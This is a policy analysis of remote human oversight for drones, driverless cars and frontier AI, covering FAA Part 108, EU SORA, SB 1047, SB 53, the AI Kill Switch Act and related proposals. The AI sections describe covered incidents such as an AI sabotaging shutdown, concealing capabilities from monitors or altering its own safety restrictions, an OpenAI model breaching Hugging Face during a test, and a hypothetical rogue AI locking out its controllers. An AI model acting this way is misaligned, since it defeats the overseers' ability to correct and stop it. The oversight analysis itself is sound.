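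Part 108 would leave the ratio of aircraft to coordinators to each manufacturer, which would state it in its operating instructions. The company flying the drones would have to stay within that ratio. It also could not give a coordinator more drones than that person could safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions", in Nilsson's summary. The FAA says it would individually evaluate proposals to fly several drones.

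The fleet caps do not limit how many drones each coordinator can oversee. Suppose a delivery company has 100 drones in the air. If the manufacturer allows 25 drones per coordinator, the company needs at least four coordinators on duty. If the manufacturer allows 50, it needs only two, though the cap of 100 is the same.

California's rules for driverless cars have no equivalent to the FAA's mention of emergencies. A coordinator who can watch 25 drones in normal conditions may be unable to handle ten that need help at once, and a company that planned only for normal conditions would break the rule. How demanding the rule is depends largely on what the FAA counts as an emergency. A sudden storm or a mobile network outage would be much harder to handle than one drone with a failing battery, because it could affect every drone in the area. It would resemble what happened to Waymo in San Francisco.

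Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to state a high ratio, since it lets customers save on wages. They know their aircraft better than anyone, but they cannot know how well a particular customer trains its staff or how often storms hit its routes. The customer's own duty is supposed to cover these factors, but a customer with thin margins may be tempted to treat the manufacturer's maximum as proof that it has met that duty.

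### The dispute over manual control

The FAA would require what it calls simplified user interaction. A design could not rely on a coordinator to fly the drone with a stick, throttle, pedals or the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as changing speed, altitude or heading. The drone's software would then work out how to carry out each command and keep the aircraft stable, even in bad weather or after an equipment failure.

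The coordinator's role falls between those of California's two kinds of remote staff, the remote assistant and the remote driver. Telling a drone to turn left is a more direct order than telling a car that a lane is clear, so the coordinator has more control than a remote assistant. But the coordinator does not steer continuously, as a remote driver does.

Industry groups and many operators objected to the requirement, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the public comments (2025). They argued that it removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots with direct control.

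The argument about a backstop is worth taking seriously because high-level commands pass through the drone's own software. If that software has misjudged the drone's position, an order to change altitude may do little good, but a pilot with a stick and a camera picture might still land it in an empty field. Similarly, a pilot inspecting a storm-damaged power line may have to steer around a hanging cable that is not on any map and that the drone fails to recognize.

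The fear of being grounded arises because the FAA would stop issuing BVLOS waivers under Part 107, and existing waivers would expire after a transition period. Operators who now fly by hand beyond sight could not continue under the old rules. DLA Piper reports that industry associations therefore asked for a simpler route into Part 108 for operators with good safety records under waivers.

In passages that DroneXL quotes, the FAA explains that the industry already relies increasingly on technology to fly safely, partly because a drone has no responsible person on board who could take over. The agency expects the pilot's role to keep shrinking. In Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here*, a contributor thinks the FAA may be right, because the national airspace could not handle thousands of small drones without automated systems that make decisions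 on the spot.

Distance also makes the pilot less able to intervene when something goes wrong. Traditional aviation rules regulate equipment because it supports the pilot, according to another article in Commercial UAV News, but a BVLOS pilot can't see the aircraft or rely on voice radio and air traffic control radar to keep it away from others. Flying manually also takes a person's full attention, so a coordinator who takes control of one drone stops watching the other 24.

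Each side is right about some operations. Manual control is a safeguard when one skilled pilot flies one inspection drone over a good link, but it is nearly worthless when a coordinator oversees a large fleet and has not flown by hand for months. The FAA could allow it for the first kind of operation and bar it for the second. This would do little harm, because an operator with one pilot per drone doesn't need automation to grow. The safety records of waiver holders would be useful evidence, although a good record alone would not show whether manual control had prevented any accidents.

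The FAA has not indicated that it will change this part of the proposal. When it reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked only about right-of-way and electronic conspicuity (devices that broadcast an aircraft's position). Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft without such a device would have to give way to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. Pilots' associations have objected strongly, according to Pilot Institute.

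A coordinator would be little help in these encounters. Outside category 5, the drone needs to detect only aircraft that broadcast their position, and a coordinator looking at the same data would also miss a helicopter that isn't broadcasting. Safety would then depend on the helicopter's pilot spotting a small drone in time. Ryan also mentions a report in which the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

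### Europe's risk assessment

The EU divides drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. Most flights beyond the pilot's sight belong in the specific category, where an operator usually needs an authorization from a national aviation authority. Regulation 2019/947 requires the operator to assess the risks first. Operators usually do this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. In 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the current version, SORA 2.5, as an accepted way to comply. An operator may use another method if its authority agrees.

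An operator first uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to work out the danger to people on the ground. It then estimates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Precautions, such as a parachute or a route away from busy airspace, can lower these risks. The results place the operation at a level from I to VI. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives and how much proof it must supply.

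One SORA objective requires the operator to determine that the command link's performance and radio frequencies suit the operation. The remote pilot must also be able to monitor the link's quality throughout the flight. Like California's rules, SORA sets no single maximum delay. It requires the riskiest operations to use licensed frequencies, which can include mobile phone bands. Part 108 would prohibit unlicensed links at a much lower level of risk, from category 2 upward.

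Other objectives deal with the crew. Staff must be trained for the operation and fit for duty, people who work together need procedures for coordinating, and the operator has to show that the controls and displays will not confuse or exhaust the crew. At the lower levels, a policy for staff to declare themselves fit is enough. From the middle levels up, the operator must also set its own duty and rest times. A US company under Part 108 would have less freedom, because the same limits of 14 hours a day and 50 a week would apply to a small survey business and a large delivery fleet.

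SORA sets no general limit on how many drones one pilot may control. An operator that wants to assign several to one person must justify this through its procedures, training and control equipment, and the authority decides whether to accept the justification. EASA has also assessed some common types of operation in advance, and these assessments do limit the number. Under PDRA-G01, which covers flights over sparsely populated areas, an operator must assign only one drone to a pilot at a time. The pilot must be able to keep control of it except when the link fails.

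European law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. It excludes such flights from the open category but permits them in the specific category, where the operator must assign the pilot's usual duties to somebody else or to another part of the operation. Part 108 could also lead to flights in which nobody can intervene, if a manufacturer's instructions call for no coordinator, but a European operator would have to describe the arrangement to its national authority and get permission for that particular operation.

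This difference also affects who decides on staffing. A European authority looks at the operator's routes, crew and equipment together, so it can refuse a ratio of drones to pilots that would be safe over farmland but too high over a town. The FAA would rely first on the ratio the manufacturer had set for the aircraft, then review the operator. The European method takes more work for each application, and two national authorities could presumably allow the same company different ratios.

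## What shutdown proposals would require of frontier AI developers

A company in the United States needs no permit to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models), though it needs one to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. No federal law requires the company to be able to shut the model down. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newer proposals would require developers to be able to shut down their models, let officials order a shutdown, or both. Few would clearly stop a company from releasing a model it can't shut down.

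### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a working off switch before they began training a model. Starting the duty that early makes sense, because engineers run and test a model long before customers see it, and it could already cause trouble then. But the bill did not create a permit. The duty would have been ongoing, and no official would have inspected the switch before training began.

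A full shutdown meant ending the training and operation of the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, clarified that limit after makers of open-weight models objected that they could not recall published copies. The limit let companies keep publishing models, but it also meant that the shutdown requirement did not cover stolen copies.

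SB 1047 would also have required developers to write down the conditions under which they would shut a model down. An engineer who notices alarming behavior is more likely to act if the company has already decided what justifies a shutdown. The bill would have required annual outside audits as well (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and an auditor might have found a broken off switch before anyone needed it.

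Newsom objected mainly to the bill singling out models by their size and cost, rather than to its shutdown clause. A California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 quotes the veto message as rejecting a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In 2026, Newsom asked state agencies to work on the same shutdown idea.

### What SB 53 says about shutdown

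SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in September 2025, does not require developers to be able to shut anything down. The July 2025 draft would have required large developers to disclose whether they had that ability, so a developer without it could have complied by saying so. The enacted text dropped this disclosure requirement. It requires large developers to publish a framework covering a list of topics, and the one closest to shutdown is how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, likewise mentions frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports in its summary, but no shutdown duty.

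A developer may still describe an off switch in its framework, and under SB 53 a large developer that breaks such a commitment faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not penalize a developer for lacking an off switch if its framework never promised one. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the whole law for setting no minimum level for what companies commit to.

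California's law is stronger on reporting. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a later California Assembly analysis (2025). Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the California Legislature's digest of the law. These summaries give the state some information about models that customers cannot use yet, which the federal shutdown bill would not provide.

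### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026, would give the main role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule imposing the shutdown duty on companies, since the bill would not impose it directly, and would then have to revisit the rule every year.

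A company would be covered if it met all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or it operates a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

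The revenue condition may fail to cover the cases where the risk is highest. The $500 million must come from "such technology", and the bill does not specify whether that means one model or a company's whole line of models. If it means one model, a system released in January would be exempt until the following January, even if it had a hundred million users by spring. The Secretary would presumably choose the broader reading, but a company facing a fine could argue for the narrower one.

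Companies that build products on another company's model could also be covered. They can stop their own products but have no access to the servers where the model runs, unless they rent those servers themselves. If the model's developer stops the model, every other customer is cut off too. The bill leaves the Secretary to decide which company should receive an order.

A developer that only publishes a model's parameters for download would probably fall outside the bill, since a download is not much like a hosted service. When updating the definitions each year, the Secretary must consider how developers make parameters available, and could close some of these gaps by rule. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

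### Four abilities and a list to consider

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing any output.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill does not define a shutdown or specify what one requires beyond stopping inference. It also omits training, which SB 1047's definition of a shutdown included. A developer could therefore comply without a quick way to halt a training run.

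The proposal directs the Secretary only to consider requiring a graduated set of measures: slowing the model or giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A rule that required only the four abilities would still be lawful, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says developers would also have to be able to throttle a system.

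This would be a loss, since the graduated measures are often more useful than a full shutdown. If a hospital's scheduling software runs on a model that has started to behave strangely, switching to last month's version may remove the danger without stopping the hospital's work. Switching to an earlier version is the nearest thing in the bill to a fallback, and a company would have to build and test that option long before an emergency. The Secretary must also consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

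The binding rule is due after 90 days, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a system down. For up to three months, companies might have to maintain a shutdown capability without official guidance on what a good one looks like.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The following events would count:

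- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without authorization.

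Only the clause on deaths and damage requires harm, so the Secretary could act on an early warning. The definition of lost control is so broad that, read literally, it could include an AI agent that ignores an instruction while working for a bank and causes no damage. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

Still, the Secretary could not order anything until an incident had happened. The bill mentions "credible risk" only when describing the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare. This requirement matters for one of the two cases that the sponsors cite, in which the Commerce Department used export control law on June 12, 2026, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to cut off everyone,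 according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for using it.

Lieu's office says Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" because the models' hacking abilities were so advanced. But an advanced ability is not a covered incident under the bill, so unless one of the models had also misbehaved, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown and Commerce would probably have used export law again.

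Under the June order, Anthropic could evidently withdraw a model from everyone but not from one group of people, because it did not know who they were. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and users, but they can target suspensions only as precisely as their knowledge of their customers allows.

### What happens after an order

A company under an order must do three things "as soon as practicable": preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. The duty to confirm promptly implies a duty to act promptly, and the Secretary could presumably write a deadline into the order. Without one, a company that took six hours might well argue that it had acted as soon as practicable. By comparison,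 California gives a driverless car company two minutes to pass an area order to its fleet.

CISA must then check that the company complied, using an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. This is the only check the bill requires, and it comes after the emergency.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Keeping the order in force during an appeal is reasonable for a dangerous system, since otherwise a company could keep the system running just by appealing.

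The bill does not specify when an order ends. Waymo knows what it has to show to return to California's freeways, but an AI developer that had fixed its model would have no such test to meet. The deadline for its request would have passed long before it finished the repair, so it would depend on the Secretary to lift the order voluntarily.

### Fines and a 30-day allowance

Fines for violating the law could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that only just meets the revenue condition, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. But a developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models would take in more each day by defying an emergency order than the $20 million it would lose in fines. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to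 intervene, and that threat would matter more to the largest companies.

A less noticed clause could weaken the whole duty: a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a company's shutdown procedure has been broken for a year, but nobody has ever tried it. If the Secretary orders a shutdown, the procedure fails, and the company repairs it three weeks later, the company could argue that it never violated the law.

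Allowances of this kind are common in regulation and usually sensible, since they encourage companies to look for faults and report them. This one would also reward companies for not looking, because the 30 days would start only when they found a defect. The problem would be smaller if the bill required companies to test their off switches regularly, since they would then find defects sooner.

### What the bill leaves out

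The bill does not require a company to test its shutdown ability before an order arrives, or to have anyone on duty who can use it. It also has no equivalent of California's 30-second limit for answering emergency officials. A company with a well-designed shutdown procedure would still have maintained a "technical capability" even if the only two engineers with permission to use it were asleep when the order came.

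CISA could fill some of these gaps. The bill lets it issue subpoenas and conduct investigations, so it could ask a company for proof that its procedure works. It might also add tests or response times to its annual rule, though a company could challenge those in court as going beyond what Congress asked for. Whether the ability worked in practice would depend on how far the agency pressed, and 90 days is not long to write a demanding rule.

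The bill covers systems offered to third parties, so it excludes models that a company uses only in-house. It also doesn't count events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as covered incidents. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exception lets developers provoke bad behavior during tests without having to report each instance to the government.

Both exclusions affect the case that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation.

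The government could argue that the testing exception doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and a system that is breaking into another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exception still applied. The exclusion of unreleased models is harder for the government to overcome. An amendment of a few lines would solve both problems by adding systems used in-house to the definitions and ending the testing exception once a system reaches outside computers.

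### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, and told Bloomberg Government that this "can be done in a lame duck session". If that fails, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus.

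Another bill, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast.

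A Senate draft may come closer to a permit. Negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws. The power to block models would work like a permit if officials examined every model before release, but more like an emergency order if developers could release first and officials stepped in only when something worried them.

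### California's 2026 recommendations

On September 18, 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside systems in several incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. It directed state agencies to speed up implementation of two new laws on AI auditors and to recommend further measures, including emergency shutdown, by November 16. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

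The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich). The report recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and it could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

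Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency. The federal bill would only require them to maintain that ability. A company can claim to maintain a shutdown procedure it has never used, but a demonstration would at least reveal one that fails under ordinary conditions.

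Legislators would have to decide when a developer must demonstrate that it can shut a model down and what happens if the demonstration fails. Requiring a successful demonstration before release would make it a permit condition, like those for driverless cars. A yearly demonstration while the developer's models stayed on sale would instead be a good way to inspect whether it was meeting an ongoing duty.

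The state's emergency power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. It would do less when a company wants to stop its system but can't, which is the problem that demonstrations are meant to detect.

The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Faster reporting matters more for a shutdown power than for ordinary oversight, because officials can't order a company to stop something they don't know about.

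The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or expertise. It might also assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies because they want the work to continue. An auditor who depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to report a failed shutdown demonstration.

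None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Moses expects some version of the shutdown power to pass. California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, and Moses notes that an earlier start would need a two-thirds vote or another special procedure. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer welcomed the report for advancing the discussion on issues such as independent evaluation, but that is not an endorsement of a state shutdown power.

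### Data centers and the EU's stop button

A parliamentary amendment proposed in the UK in 2026 concerns data centers. SB 1047 had earlier included a similar clause, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run a model. The advantage of this approach is that operators can cut off a developer that refuses to act or has lost control of its systems. But a large model usually runs at several sites, so closing one data center may only move the work elsewhere, and it may also cut off unrelated customers.

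Of these laws, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring a stop button. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state".

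Those last words go further than the American bill, which does not address the condition of a system after it stops. They resemble the minimal risk condition for driverless cars, which also does not specify what counts as safe in a given case. The Act also requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not set a number of people or a response time.

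Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Compliance with Article 14 is therefore a condition for entering the market. For most of the uses on the EU's list, however, the maker carries out the assessment itself, and no official has to test the stop button first. California's driverless car companies also certify many things about themselves, but the DMV can still refuse them a permit.

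Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 applies to a frontier model only when somebody builds it into a high-risk system. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks, but do not expressly require an off switch. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

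| Provision | Status | Legal form | Check on the off switch before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, shutdown ability | Vetoed in 2024 | Standing duty, starting before training | None by the state; annual outside audits |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Standing duty to publish and report, with no shutdown requirement | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act, four abilities | In a House committee | Standing duty | None required |
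| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown orders | In a House committee | Emergency power | None; an incident must come first |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Power to block unsafe models; a permit condition if review comes before release | Depends on the final text |
| California's recommendations, demonstrated ability | No law yet | Standing duty or permit condition, depending on the legislation | A demonstration, at a time still to be decided |
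| California's recommendations, shutdown orders | No law yet | Emergency power | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Condition for entering the market | Usually the maker's own assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Enforcement power | None |

The federal bill would impose only a standing duty, though some supporters describe the bill as if it were a permit condition. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said when endorsing the bill that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch".

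### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the shutdown proposals are dangerously unclear about who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

The bill deals fairly well with the question of who decides. It names one official, requires consultation with two others, and provides for a report to Congress and review by a court. Anthropic had less process than this in June, when Commerce applied a law written for exports. Lieu argues that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and the bill supplies a process. Its weakness is that the Secretary who issues an order also decides the first appeal against it.

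Klaassen and Frazier make a stronger argument about what an order would shut off. A frontier model may serve millions of people directly and thousands of companies through their own products, and neither the government nor the developer will know everything it is used for. The sponsors answer with the graduated framework, which Lieu's office says would match the government's tools to the severity of the incident. But the bill only asks the Secretary to consider requiring those tools. If companies never build them, the Secretary may have to choose, much as Anthropic did with its foreign users, between cutting off everyone and doing nothing.

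The bill's criteria for a shutdown are both too broad and too narrow. They might cover an agent that harmlessly disobeys an instruction, but they would not cover a model that could help attackers take down a power grid until an incident had occurred. Setting a severity threshold for loss of control and allowing shutdowns on strong evidence of imminent harm would fix much of this. However, a power to act before harm occurs would be easier to abuse, because officials can disagree about a forecast more easily than about an event.

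Other critics think a required off switch is itself a danger. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that mandated controls could create new weaknesses throughout the country's digital infrastructure, and compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption devices that the US government could unlock. It instead recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability.

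The comparison with the Clipper plan is only partly fair. The government would have held copies of the keys under that plan, whereas the Kill Switch Act leaves the switch with the company, whose staff can already take its servers offline. The concern makes more sense if a company responds to the law by building one simple, fast command to stop everything, because an attacker who gained access to it could disable every service that relies on the model. The company could reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, but both would then have to be reachable at any hour.

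The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) points to a circularity in the bill. Interference with a shutdown instruction would allow the Secretary to issue another to the same company that had just failed to carry out the first. The article opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out, but treats this scenario as science fiction.

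## How long an intervention takes and what the machine does meanwhile

Remote help is useful only if it takes effect before the machine's situation becomes dangerous. A driverless car stopped on a quiet street can wait several minutes for an answer, but one approaching a child in the road can't wait at all. Companies that publish a response time usually give the network delay, which is a small part of the time an intervention takes.

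### Six delays

Suppose a driverless car meets something that it can't handle. Six things have to happen before a remote employee can change what the car does:

1. The car's software, or somebody nearby, notices the problem.
2. A request for help reaches the employee, along with camera images.
3. The employee works out what is happening around the car.
4. The employee decides what the car should do.
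5. The command travels back to the car.
6. The car carries it out.

Help arrives in time if these delays add up to less than the time the system can safely wait. That limit can change from one minute to the next. A car that is harmlessly blocking a lane has only seconds left once an ambulance comes up behind it.

The time taken to notice a problem is easy to forget. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants do not continuously monitor cars and instead answer requests from the cars' software. If the software does not detect a problem, it sends no request, and nobody at the company learns of the problem until a passenger, a police officer or a passerby calls. The company's records could then show an excellent response time, because they would start with the call.

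### What a delay costs in distance

A car traveling at 40 km/h covers 11.1 meters every second. It travels 2.8 meters during a delay of 250 milliseconds, and 111 meters if a person takes ten seconds to respond.

The 250 milliseconds is Waymo's median one-way delay between its cars and its assistants abroad. The images have to reach the assistant and the answer has to come back, so the network adds about half a second. With the ten seconds for the person, the total is 10.5 seconds, during which the car travels about 117 meters. If the car's own software braked firmly instead, at 3.4 meters per second squared, the car would stop within about 18 meters and would have been standing still for seven seconds when the remote command arrived.

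The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicle approval, describes some driving functions as operating over milliseconds, such as braking for a hazard that has just appeared. Others operate over seconds, such as choosing a lane or judging a gap in traffic. Only onboard automation can perform the millisecond functions. While the car is moving, remote staff are usually too slow for the functions that take seconds as well, because a gap that an assistant approves may close before the car receives the answer.

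Remote help works for situations that will not have changed when the answer arrives. A road closure or a parked truck blocking a lane will still be there in a minute. A regulator therefore should not accept weak collision avoidance in exchange for a well-staffed control room, because the staff can't respond fast enough to make up for it.

### Network delays in real fleets

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives companies' figures for the delay between the car and the remote employee, based on an investigation that began in February 2026. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and about 250 for those abroad. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds. May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500, and Zoox's worst case was 333. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the employee and 80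 to travel back. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

Worst-case delays are more useful than averages here because a link is most likely to slow down when the network is crowded, which may also be when many cars need help. The median delay does not show how long the slowest messages take.

Markey's office considers the differences between companies a serious safety risk and points out that no federal standard limits the delay. But it acknowledges that no research has established what delay would be dangerous in remote assistance.

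The delay matters more at Tesla, whose remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car moves 2.2 meters in half a second, enough to hit a pedestrian whom the remote driver hasn't yet seen on the screen. Some of Waymo's US staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but the company told Markey that this had never happened outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). At 2 mph, a car moves 45 centimeters in half a second. The EU regulation similarly lets a remote operator request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, with the car's software still driving.

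The companies also told Markey's office that their software would reject dangerous or outdated advice. The office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. We can't tell from one case how often the software misses bad advice, and nobody has shown that a slow connection caused the error. Still, a fast answer can be wrong, and an assistant under pressure to reply within seconds may make more mistakes.

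### How quickly people respond

*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), a study by Newcastle University researchers, measured how quickly remote drivers responded to requests from a 40-tonne automated truck on real roads in northeast England, with a safety driver on board. The truck asked them either to take over the driving or to make a "go" or "no go" decision. When the remote drivers had been watching the truck constantly, they first moved or spoke an average of 2.9 seconds after a request. When the same people had been reading on a tablet, they took an average of 8.2 seconds, and their decisions came 4.2 seconds later than when they had been watching.

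For comparison, people in the driver's seat take over from an automated system in 2.72 seconds on average, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review that cites an analysis of 520 published cases. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. An attentive remote driver therefore seems to start responding about as fast as a person in the car, though studies define the response differently.

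The slower figure is probably more realistic for a commercial service. One of the experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) stressed that remote operation is economical only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. Monitoring is less distracting than reading a tablet, but the operator still has to switch to a car they were not watching. The first response is only the start of the work, so ten seconds is a reasonable estimate for a simple request but too low for a confusing one.

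Other experiments examined what happens once a person is steering. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) put 25 people in a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Each person completed five drives past obstacles such as a construction site, an object rolling into the road and pedestrians getting off a bus. The equipment itself took about 413 milliseconds to show the result of a steering movement, and the researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds to that and reduced the video quality.

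With a 300-millisecond delay, participants changed steering direction more often than with a 100-millisecond delay, a sign that they were correcting their own corrections. Their heart rates also rose. They crashed 2.29 times as often, but crashes were rare and the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 31% fewer crashes to more than seven times as many. The participants were mostly young people from a university rather than professional remote drivers. The study is therefore better evidence that delay makes remote driving harder than that it causes crashes.

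Remote drivers seem to improve with practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyzed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car stepped in because of the remote driver's performance. As remote drivers gained experience, they braked, accelerated and steered less harshly. A driverless service has no safety driver to correct a beginner's mistakes, so its remote drivers would need to gain that experience elsewhere first.

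The last of the six delays is in the machine. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured how closely a remotely driven vehicle followed steering commands and found that the network and steering system together could delay a movement by up to 750 milliseconds. The researchers considered the vehicle safe only below 20 km/h. A faster network would not have removed the steering system's share of that delay.

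### When a car loses its link

If remote help doesn't come in time, safety depends on what the car does instead. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often go into a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side of the road, when they can't communicate with remote staff in time. This is sensible if the car's driving system still works, because the system can look for a good place to stop.

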